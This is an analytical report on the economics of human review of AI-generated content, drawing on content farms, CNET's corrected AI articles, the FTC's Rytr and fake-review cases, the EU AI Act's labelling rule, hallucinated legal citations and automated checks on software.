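A content farm earns advertising money only from pages that people find. Graphite collected Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Its study *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reported that AI had written 14% of the articles in those results, but only 7% of the articles ranked first. AI had written 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity. A separate Graphite study, *Pure AI Content Rarely Ranks*, estimated that about 3% of search results were purely AI-generated pages and 12% were pages more than half AI-generated.

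The true shares in the June 2025 study were probably even lower. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of human texts, misses a share *m* of machine texts and flags a share *q* of the sample, the true share is

(*q* − *f*)/(1 − *f* − *m*)

Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of AI-written ones. If its error rates were the same on search results, correcting for them lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%.

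Graphite suspects that the share of new articles written by AI stopped growing because publishers noticed how badly those articles ranked. That may be right, but search results also include articles from before ChatGPT, so AI-written articles should make up a smaller share of search results than of new articles even if they ranked equally well. Graphite also compared AI-written and human-written pages that appeared for the same search term, and the human-written ones ranked higher. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the site, since an established newspaper would probably outrank a new content farm whoever wrote the articles.

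Other companies' products filter less than Google's. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Microsoft's Bing, and 44% of them returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top ten. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites. In October 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's answers were drawing on imitation local news sites that Google's products avoided promoting.

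### Google's rule on scaled content

In March 2024 Google replaced its old rule against automatically generated spam with a ban on "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help people. The ban applies whether a person or a program wrote the pages. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written company blogs, links such policies to the difficulty of detecting AI text once somebody has reworded it. Google also banned buying expired web addresses to exploit their previous owners' rankings. That April it said that low-quality, unoriginal content in its results had fallen by 45%, a figure outsiders could not check.

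The policy doesn't depend on whether pages are true, so ten thousand accurate pages can break it. A fact-checker would therefore do little to protect a content farm, but publishing more slowly might help. The owner of a small site that recommends software wrote on longform.social that in 2026 the site put up more than 600 AI-written pages at once, after adding two to five a day. Three days later, its appearances in Google's results fell from over 10,000 a day to between 50 and 60. The owner had spent about $40 in total. The timing of the drop suggests a penalty, though the account doesn't prove one.

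*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found many complaints since 2024 about falling income from search and advertising schemes. Some spammers who complained turned to language models to publish more, hoping to make up for lower earnings per page. But they also reported substantial human work to stop Google from rating their sites as low quality. Even a content farm may have a reason to bring people back when a platform can penalize its whole site, although their job is to make pages look valuable rather than to check that they are true.

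Google has had more trouble with Discover, the feed of suggested articles in its phone app. Manach told Jordaan that almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites Discover recommended most in France in the summer of 2025 were AI-generated. The audience-measurement company Médiamétrie found that the 250 most recommended of these sites were reaching 15 to 16 million people a month in December and 23 million by April 2026. In Waugh (2025), *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, a Google spokesman said that the company kept the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. His claim and these figures could both be true, because a very small share of the farms' articles could still reach millions of people.

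### CNET's reviewed articles

CNET, an American technology site, also published machine-written articles in bulk, but it told readers that people checked them. In November 2022 its finance team began using a model to write basic explainers such as "What Is Compound Interest?". The Desk (2023) reported that some of them contained links earning CNET and its owner, the marketing company Red Ventures, a commission when readers bought a product. This made the business similar to a content farm's.

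CNET used an "internally designed AI engine", not ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*. The Decoder reported that editors used it to create drafts, then edited and expanded them. Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, promised that an editor with expertise in the subject would review, fact-check and edit every article before publication, B&T reported.

In January 2023 the website Futurism revealed the experiment and then found errors. The article on compound interest said that $10,000 deposited at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. CNET then audited all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them. Only a "small number" needed substantial correction, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording. Roush's *CNET found errors in more than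 half of its AI stories* (2023) quotes The Verge as reporting that some correction notes said CNET had replaced phrases that were "not entirely original".

CNET's editors had approved 41 articles that the company later thought needed fixing, though not all of them were false. The audit doesn't show how many mistakes the editors had caught in the drafts. CNET also did not audit a similar set of human-written explainers for comparison, and some of those would surely have needed corrections too.

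The interest error suggests one way an editor can miss a mistake in fluent text. The figure of $10,300 is the correct year-end balance, so an editor who checked the multiplication would have confirmed it. To notice that the word "earn" was wrong, the editor had to read the sentence as a saver would, and an editor who expects a draft to be nearly right may not read that closely. CNET didn't say how long its editors spent on each article.

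In the cost model, a check that catches a share *k* of bad outputs is worth doing only if *k*(1 − *p*)*D* is greater than *r*. CNET had a reason to have editors because it stood to lose a good deal from a bad article, but the size of that loss did not raise *k*. The promise of expert review may have made the errors more embarrassing.

CNET paused the tool. It changed the byline from "CNET Money Staff" to "CNET Money" and moved the AI disclosure, which readers had previously seen only by hovering over the byline. It also promised better plagiarism checks. Later that month, according to MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*, a Red Ventures editor told staff that the improved tool would give each text an "AI likeness" score, to help make sure that the company's articles still sounded human and that nobody would tag them as AI content. This automated check would not have caught the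 interest error.

### Why the same error costs CNET more

A content farm could have published the sentence about the $10,300 without consequences, but CNET had to audit 77 articles, publish 41 corrections and explain itself to the press. The articles made up about 1% of what CNET published in that period, but they raised doubts about the rest. Wikipedia's editors later stopped treating CNET as a generally reliable source, citing the AI articles among their reasons.

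An anonymous owner can abandon a name that has become a liability. Waugh reports that the operators of French farms often move to new addresses once someone exposes them, and the owner of the site with the 600 pages had paid $20 for its address. CNET had spent more than two decades building its name and could not replace it. Other journalists had a reason to check CNET's articles, since an error by a well-known rival makes a good story, but nobody is likely to audit 290,000 posts by invented authors.

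A false article may even earn a farm more than a true one. Manach said that two publishers made over $2 million in three months from one English-language site on Discover. He thinks readers spent a long time on its deceptive articles because they were examining them and writing complaints, and that Google's software wrongly treated this time as a sign of interest. Outsiders can't confirm that explanation. If it is right, *D* was negative for this site, and a reviewer who removed the falsehoods would have cost it both wages and revenue.

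### Who pays for the errors

Companies pay to advertise on content farms, often without knowing it, beside text they would probably not have chosen. In October 2025 a farm called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to end its Super Bowl sponsorship because the Puerto Rican rapper Bad Bunny had been chosen for the halftime show. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. NewsGuard found adverts for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies on the story, and had earlier counted 141 well-known brands advertising on such farms within two months.

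Content farms take news publishers' articles and then compete with those publishers for readers and advertising money. More than 40 French media organisations took legal action against one site that, according to Manach, was copying about 6,000 articles a day. The farms' errors can also end up in real newspapers. Waugh describes how human journalists on other sites repeated a false story that cars over ten years old would soon need an annual inspection.

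The harm to readers is harder to trace. Google Discover recommended invented stories that the French government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine, and that grandparents would no longer be able to transfer money to their grandchildren. Three quarters of visitors to the most recommended French farms were 50 or older. Some may have worried or moved their savings, but nobody has measured how many.

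On 31 October 2024, thousands of people lined Dublin city centre for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Many had read about it on a website run from Pakistan that listed Halloween events and earned money from adverts. The police asked the crowd to go home, and the site's owner apologised and called the listing a mistake. The site used AI for some of its writing, although a person may have made this error. A call to the city council would have caught it, but the owner would have had to pay for the call, while the families in the street lost their evening because nobody had checked.

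## Fake reviews, the Rytr order and the legal weight of human review

A phone call could have corrected the Dublin parade listing, but nothing can correct a fake product review, because its main claim, that the writer used the product, is false. If a fake review of a dog shampoo says that an invented dog's coat is shinier, changing "shinier" to "softer" doesn't make the review more accurate.

Errors matter least in fake reviews. A shop can test whether its jacket is waterproof before it publishes the claim, but someone who orders a fake review has no real experience to check the text against. Almost any fluent text will do if it praises the right product. The unusable outputs are mostly refusals, reviews with the wrong opinion, and texts so similar that a platform's software flags them.

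Shoppers who look only at the average rating may never see the text of reviews. A company with ten genuine one-star reviews needs 70 fake five-star reviews to raise its average to 4.5, regardless of their wording.

Businesses can also get fake reviews from people. *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project (Osborne, 2026), describes black markets that operate openly, often through Facebook, where sellers offer free products or commissions in return for five-star reviews on sites such as Amazon and Google Maps. A language model can write the reviews, but the seller still needs accounts that the platform accepts, as the operator of a propaganda network does.

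### What Rytr sold

Rytr, an American company, sells a writing tool that drafts emails, story plots, adverts and other texts. From April 2021 it also offered a "Testimonial & Review" feature. The user picked a language and a tone, typed a few words and received up to three versions of a review. Unlimited output cost $29 a month.

The FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, gives examples of the tool's reviews. When a user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Some of the invented details were odd, and an attentive reader might have questioned them. A review of a replica Gucci canvas bag praised its hard shell, and a review of a roofing company was written as if by a roofer who had been hiring the company for two years.

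Rytr's records showed that 630 subscribers had generated more than 100 reviews each, and 24 had generated more than 10,000 each. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022. At the monthly subscription price, each of those 39,200 reviews cost less than a tenth of a cent. Reading them all at 20 seconds each would have taken about 218 hours, which is more than a full-time employee works in a month.

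### Supplying the means to deceive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Rytr had not posted any reviews itself, so the FTC relied on a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company that gives others the means to deceive the public is also responsible for the deception. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its products as wool. The shops knew the labels were wrong but their customers did not, and the court held the manufacturer responsible.

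The FTC argued that Rytr's review feature had little or no legitimate use. The tool added specific details that the user had not supplied, so its reviews would almost certainly be false for whoever posted them. Because the tool could write any number of them from very little input, the FTC said its "likely only use" was to help subscribers deceive shoppers. The FTC also called the service unfair, a charge that requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and no benefit outweighs. It argued that shoppers could not tell the reviews from real ones and that honest businesses would lose sales.

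Two consumer organisations supported the case. Consumer Reports (2024) told the FTC that fake reviews persist because violators and the platforms that tolerate them face too few consequences. Truth in Advertising (2024) similarly argued that the success of dishonest practices depends largely on how well the authorities enforce the law.

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 barred it for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating consumer reviews. The order imposed no fine, and Rytr had withdrawn the feature before the FTC announced the case. The ban did not cover a general writing tool that could also write reviews, so a subscriber could probably still have got a review by asking for a short text by a happy dog owner under another heading.

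### Did anyone read the drafts?

Two of the five commissioners voted against the case. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that people can commit fraud with almost anything that helps them write, including pencils, printers and word processors. He compared Rytr's tool with the video recorder, which the Supreme Court had refused to treat as violating copyright law merely because people could use it to copy films. A customer who found writing difficult could use Rytr to draft an honest review. Ferguson accepted that the FTC may act against a supplier that knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to deceive. He also said he might have supported the case if the tool had no legitimate use.

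Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the majority had assumed users posted the drafts without correcting them. She asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it meant people to post blindly. She thought that even an invented detail could help an honest reviewer. A dog owner who reads in the draft that the shampoo reduced shedding may remember that the dog has been shedding more, and correct the review to say so.

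Both dissenters stressed that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. This was a serious gap, because the FTC knew what subscribers had generated but not what they had done with it. Some of the 39,200 handbag reviews may have been spare versions that the subscriber threw away.

Holyoak's example of the dog owner shows that the same draft can be true or false depending on who posts it. A real customer can correct the draft from memory, which is what a human check is for. But nobody has bought and tried enough replica handbags to write thousands of honest reviews of them. If the subscriber who ordered those reviews had read every one, the subscriber could have improved them only by making them more convincing, for example by deleting the hard shell from the review of the canvas bag. The chance that a user will edit the draft is therefore a good defence of the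 tool as ordinary customers might use it, but a poor defence of its heaviest use.

Ferguson's comparison with pencils has a similar weakness, because a pencil maker keeps no record of what its customers write. Rytr's records showed how many reviews subscribers had generated and on what subjects. One subscriber with a business email address had generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name. A case limited to such accounts might have met Ferguson's test, but the FTC would still have had to show that Rytr had reason to know what these subscribers were doing. It did not allege that anyone at Rytr had looked at the records.

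### The FTC reverses itself

A year later Ferguson was the FTC's chairman. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to review its past orders and try to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to the FTC, it set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025. The commission's only two remaining members both voted in favor, and Rytr consented. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) called it exceptionally rare for the agency to reopen a settled case and cancel the order on its own initiative.

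The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissents. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material for its customers to pass on, its tool was not inherently deceptive, and the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew of any unlawful use. The unfairness charge failed because the FTC had not shown that the tool was likely to injure anyone, or that any injury would outweigh the benefits.

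The new order wrongly lists "creating an editable first draft of a review" among the legitimate uses that the complaint acknowledged. The paragraph it cites mentions only that the tool quickly generated detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little effort, and elsewhere the complaint said the feature had no significant legitimate use. The editable draft was the dissenters' idea. The complaint was still flawed because it identified no posted review, but the error makes the two sides look closer than they were. Neither side had evidence about how often subscribers edited their drafts.

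No court ruled on the case, so a future commission could try the same theory against another company. The doctrine also still stands. The FTC voted 5–0 for an order against Sitejabber, a review platform that it accused of giving its clients ratings from shoppers who had not yet received their orders. The FTC said this gave the clients the means to misrepresent those ratings as coming from customers who had received their orders. Unlike Rytr, which had supplied a tool, Sitejabber had supplied the misleading ratings itself.

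### How many reviews a machine wrote

Measurements suggest that language models had written a few per cent of the reviews on large platforms by 2024 and 2025. In December 2024 the Transparency Company, which sells software for detecting fake reviews, reported on 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It judged nearly 14% likely to be fake, and was highly confident that a model had written all or part of 2.3 million, or about 3%. In 2025 Pangram Labs, whose software NewsGuard uses to find content farms, estimated that models had also written about 3% of some 30,000 reviews of best-selling products on Amazon.

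The two figures are closer than one would expect, given that the companies examined different platforms with different methods. Both companies sell detectors, and short reviews give a detector little text to analyze. Models have also improved since, and the present share could easily be higher.

A machine-written review is also not necessarily fake. Most of those that Pangram found on Amazon had a "verified purchase" label. Some of the reviewers may have been real customers who wanted help with the wording, as Ferguson imagined, and others may have been recruits whom the seller repaid for the purchase. If the Transparency Company is right, most fake reviews are not machine-written either. Even if all 2.3 million reviews it identified as AI-written were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the roughly 10 million it considered fake.

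### The 2024 rule against fake reviews

A month before it announced the Rytr case, the FTC adopted the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024. All five commissioners, including Ferguson and Holyoak, voted for it. The rule bans reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the experience was like. The ban applies to such reviews even if they are AI-generated or are star ratings without text. According to the FTC's announcement, a business breaks the rule by creating or selling these reviews, or by buying them when it knew or should have known they were fake.

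Fake reviews were already illegal as a deceptive practice, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed the FTC's quickest way of recovering customers' losses. Under the rule, the FTC can seek that money in a single lawsuit, and it can also ask for a civil penalty if the business knew, or clearly should have known, that it was breaking the rule. The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation in 2024 and later rose to $53,088, the figure still given in Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). Courts decide how to count violations and can set much lower penalties.

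The rule does not make platforms responsible for merely hosting other people's reviews. Its definition of a consumer review also excludes remarks on sites such as Reddit that have no section for reviews, although a remark that an advertiser paid for may count as a testimonial.

The FTC sent its first batch of warning letters, to ten companies, on the day it set the Rytr order aside, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. The agency had stopped pursuing Rytr, which makes a writing tool, but was still pursuing businesses that used fake reviews, a change that Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes in its title.

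In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that it claimed would make children taller. According to the complaint, employees and vendors had written some of its reviews, customers had received free products or discounts for five-star reviews, and bots ran fake social media profiles for the company. The final order sets a judgment of $4 million, of which TruHeight and its two principals must pay $750,000 because they could not afford the rest. The case also covered unsupported health claims, so the judgment is not for fake reviews alone.

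A lawsuit against Premium Home Service, a Chicago company, followed on 11 May, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. The FTC alleges that the company created thousands of online listings for fake home-repair businesses and used invented five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. The FTC also alleges that employees and their relatives wrote some of the invented reviews and that the company bought others.

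Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the fashion retailer SHEIN would pay $100 million to settle several FTC claims, including one that it had suppressed negative reviews. Neither the TruHeight case nor the Premium Home Service case depended on showing that a language model had written the reviews; both companies allegedly used people to write them.

### A penalty that a human check cannot avoid

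If the rule's maximum penalty of about $53,000 applies, a fake review that brings in $1 of profit loses money on average once the chance of a penalty for that review exceeds about one in 53,000. The deterrent is much weaker in practice, because the FTC has brought few cases and the courts may set lower penalties.

A large penalty can discourage an operator from posting fake reviews, but it gives them no reason to pay someone to check the reviews first. In the rule for skipping the check, *D* matters because a checker can prevent some bad outputs. A checker can't make a fake review genuine, so the operator faces the same penalty whether or not anyone reads it before it is posted.

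The law affects the seller of the leaky jacket differently. The seller can avoid a penalty by deleting the word "waterproof", and so has a reason to pay someone to check for such claims. A larger penalty strengthens that reason. The same is true of an honest company that helps its customers write reviews, since a customer who reads the draft can remove anything that didn't happen.

### Article 50(4): label the text or review it

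The European Union's AI Act rewards human review directly. Article 50(4) applies to organisations that use AI to generate or alter text and publish it to inform the public "on matters of public interest". They must disclose that the text is artificial. They need not do so if the text has been through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions are necessary, so an anonymous site cannot escape the label just by having someone read its articles. (There is a separate exception for uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

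The duty in Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year did not change this date, but they postponed other parts of the Act. They also gave companies with AI systems already on the market more time to meet a separate duty to mark generated content in a form that software can detect.

The article covers much of what content farms and imitation newspapers publish, such as stories about taxes or war. It probably doesn't cover most product reviews or adverts, which rarely inform the public about matters of public interest. Other EU law already bans fake consumer reviews.

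The Act does not define human review. An editor who reads each article and can reject it would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether "editorial control" includes an editor who writes instructions for the model and reads a sample of the results. That would not be a human check as this report defines it. Under the first draft of a voluntary code of practice, published in December 2025, organisations that rely on the exemption would keep records, including who held editorial responsibility, when that person approved the text, and what staff and procedures they used for review.

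For a publisher who obeys the law, the exemption changes the sum. Let *ℓ* be what the publisher loses by labelling a text, for example because fewer people click on it. Publishing without a check now pays only when

(1 − *p*)*D* + *ℓ* < *r*

Suppose a news page would earn $10 and the label drives away a tenth of its readers. The label then costs the publisher $1, while a five-minute check at Musser's midpoint wage costs 46 cents, so the check is worth paying for even if an error would cost the publisher nothing. If readers ignore the label, *ℓ* is close to zero and the article gives the publisher no new reason to check.

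A publisher who breaks the law compares the cost of the check with the expected fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A content farm with a turnover of $500,000 therefore risks at most $15,000. If it has 10,000 unlabelled pages and a 10% chance of the full fine, the expected fine is 15 cents per page, a third of the cost of the check.

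### Approval without reading

Approving articles quickly would be a cheaper way to comply, because the exemption requires a process of review but does not set a minimum time per article or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. At five seconds each, one person could approve all 8,913 of the French agency LKM's articles in about 12 hours, instead of spending months reading them. Each approval would cost less than a cent at the same wage. If these approvals counted as review, they would save the agency the whole cost of the label.

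A formal duty can thus produce reviewers who approve everything. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that required human oversight of them. He concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies can make faulty software look acceptable. Article 50(4) could have a similar effect on readers, because a text without a label looks like ordinary journalism even if its reviewer spent five seconds on it. Sincere review does not guarantee accuracy either. CNET had editors and a publisher that accepted responsibility, so its finance articles would probably have needed no label.

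Records make fake approval riskier. If an authority asked LKM for its approval times and found thousands of approvals in one day, the agency would have trouble arguing that anyone had read the articles. Editorial responsibility may matter more than the review, because it gives people harmed by an article someone to complain about or sue. That raises *D* for a publisher with money and a reputation and makes a careful check more worthwhile, but a company with no assets risks almost nothing by accepting responsibility.

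### Firms with an address

Such rules work best against publishers that the authorities can find and that have something to lose. TruHeight had named principals, a product and a bank account, yet the FTC could collect less than a fifth of the judgment. Premium Home Service was based in Chicago but traded under scores of invented names, since at least 2018 according to the complaint. The case took about eight years to reach court.

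The law is harder still to enforce against foreign and covert operators. The AI Act applies to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their systems, so in principle CopyCop has to label its French articles. In practice, an authority must find out who runs a site, show that a model wrote the text and nobody reviewed it, and then collect the fine. CopyCop's leaked prompts would make the second step unusually easy, and investigators have already named the man behind the sites. But he lives in Russia, and EU sanctions against him did not stop the wider operation.

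## Comparison cases: court filings, software and formal proofs

In March 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. This was half a year before DCWeekly, the early CopyCop site, began rewriting its articles with a language model. If people keep checking wherever mistakes have serious consequences for the publisher, court filings should be among the last texts to go out unchecked. Lawyers sign what they file, and a judge can fine them or bar them from the court, so they are much easier to hold responsible than the man behind CopyCop.

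### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late, Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz researched the reply with ChatGPT, and the reply cited court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that LoDuca had read it before signing, but only for style and grammar. LoDuca looked up none of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

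Schwartz looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one. He told the court he had believed that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases", and had assumed the decision was unpublished or hard to get. When Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases either, the judge ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca then filed extracts that ChatGPT had also written. The *Varghese* extract begins with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then discusses an Anish Varghese who missed a flight because of overbooking.

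Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

LoDuca's reading was a human check, since he could have refused to sign. It failed because he was looking for clumsy sentences, which language models rarely write. By the measure used for CNET's editors, his check could catch almost none of the bad outputs.

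### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about such material, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented content. The list therefore leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't write about.

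By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had found 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far, which would come to about 200 by the end of December at the same pace. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models. Some of the latest drop may disappear as he finds more of the recent decisions. Even so, 2026 accounts for 1,390 of the cases, compared with 944 for all earlier years together.

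Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in the database in October, 885 of them from people representing themselves and 587 from lawyers. Someone without a lawyer usually has no legal training and no subscription to a legal database, and paying a lawyer to check the filing might cost more than the claim is worth. In the cost model, that person's review cost *r* is very high, so skipping the check can make sense even when a mistake may lose the case.

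The type of error is changing too. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's remark that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder for software to catch. A program can detect a citation to a case that does not exist, but a real case cited for something it does not support will pass, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains, so a person has to read the decision.

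*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case decided in November 2026, in which a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief were not in the decisions he had cited. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the decisions in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI.

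### Why lawyers skipped a check that was worth making

Schwartz said he had misjudged the error rate. Under the rule for skipping the check, a lawyer who thinks a model never invents cases expects to lose nothing by filing its output unread, however severe the penalty. Specialist products can encourage the same mistake. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

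By 2026, few lawyers can have been unaware that models invent cases. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. But a lawyer who knows about the problem can still underestimate how common it is. If 2% of a model's drafts contain an invented case, a lawyer has a 36% chance of seeing 50 good drafts in a row, and may well stop checking before the first bad one.

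Time pressure is a poor explanation for *Mata*. The court had given the lawyers an extra month, and Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation. Time pressure may explain more in other cases. Confirming that 20 cases exist takes a few minutes, but reading them closely enough to confirm what they decided could take a day. A lawyer paid by the hour can charge the client for that day, while one who works for a fixed fee or a share of the winnings earns nothing extra for it. Langham (2026) argues in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* that a tool that writes a brief in seconds creates a powerful temptation to skip verification.

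The penalties are also smaller than the news coverage suggests. Langham reports that 97 of the 524 American cases from 2025 in the database led to a fine or another payment. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Suppose one draft in 50 contains a fabrication, courts notice half of these, and a lawyer who gets caught has a 27% chance of paying $3,000. The expected payment is then about $8 per filing, which would pay for a minute or two of a lawyer's time.

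That sum leaves out the worst outcomes, which matter more than the median. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers only $2,500 each but suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge removed a California lawyer from another case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs. The largest sum Vaquill found in an American case involving a lawyer was $110,204. Losses like these are rare enough that a lawyer may never have met a colleague who suffered one.

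Much of the harm falls on people other than the lawyer. Castel's list of those harmed by fake decisions includes the opponent, who spends time and money exposing them, the court, which loses time it needs for other cases, and the client, who may lose the chance to make a good argument from real cases. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a case involving invented police testimony. The lawyer was fined, but the client, who was trying to overturn a murder conviction, had more at stake. Some lawyers still win, Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), because they were right about the rest of the case.

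Court filings therefore count against the claim that people keep human checks where errors have serious consequences, but they are weaker evidence than the fines and headlines make them seem. The lawyer's own expected loss was often modest, so errors in some of these filings mattered less to the lawyer than they appeared to. The database also can't show how common unchecked filings are, because nobody knows how many lawyers use a model and check its work properly. American courts receive tens of millions of cases a year, and Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many hallucination cases, all things considered.

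### How software gets checked without a reader

Mistakes in software can cost its publisher as much as mistakes in a court filing, but programmers have spent decades building programs that find them. A change to a large piece of software usually goes through several automated checks:

1. A compiler translates the code into instructions for the machine. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, for instance by adding a date to a name.
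2. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers.
3. In a staged release, a small share of users, perhaps 1%, get the new version first. Monitoring software compares their crashes and error messages with everyone else's, and restores the old version if the new one does worse.

Suppose an online shop wants to take 10% off orders of $100 or more, and a model writes code that takes off $10 instead. The compiler accepts it because subtracting $10 is valid code. A test with a $100 order passes, since the right answer is $90 either way. A test with a $200 order would expose the mistake, but only if somebody thought to include one. The staged release shows nothing wrong because the program doesn't crash and few customers work out what their discount should have been. A person reading the code might spot the error in seconds.

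The checks can also be faulty. In July 2024, in an incident that didn't involve language models, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bug in its validation program let the update through, and the company sent it to all its customers at once. CrowdStrike later promised to release updates in stages.

Tests also miss problems of quality. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in 2026 that maintainers of several open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

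Automated checks change the skipping rule. If they catch a share *q* of the bad changes, dropping the human reviewer pays when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*D* < *r*

Suppose that 90% of a model's changes are good, that tests catch 95% of the bad ones, and that a review takes $50 of a programmer's time. Then one change in 200 is bad and gets past the tests, so skipping the review saves money if such a change costs less than $10,000. Without the tests, the limit would be $500. A staged release also reduces *D*. A fault that would cost $100,000 if it reached every user costs about $1,000 if the company notices it when it has reached only 1% of them.

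### How much code nobody reads

AI generated 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, and human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes how the bottleneck in her team at Google moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. When a draft costs almost nothing, the reviewer is most of the expense, so review is the obvious thing to cut for a company that wants to go faster.

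In October 2026, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that some components of AI research are being automated, but that humans remain involved.

The share of changes at Google that nobody reads could be higher or lower than 12%, because the figure is based on whether a programmer steered the change, not whether anyone read it. A programmer may tell an agent to try a different approach and then approve the result without reading it. A change that an agent completed alone may still have gone to a human reviewer before joining the main code.

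In a survey that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a reason to publicise this gap. A colleague may also have read some of the code later. Still, many of these developers evidently sometimes skip a check that they believe to be useful.

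Employers may be part of the reason programmers skip reviews. 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* cites a designer at a medium-sized technology company who said there was no way to judge whether so much code was well written or secure, with hundreds of colleagues producing it at the same rate. The article also quotes a complaint that the quality of the output mattered less than the staff's willingness to take part. If a manager rewards the use of AI, a programmer who skips a review may lose nothing when a fault appears two years later.

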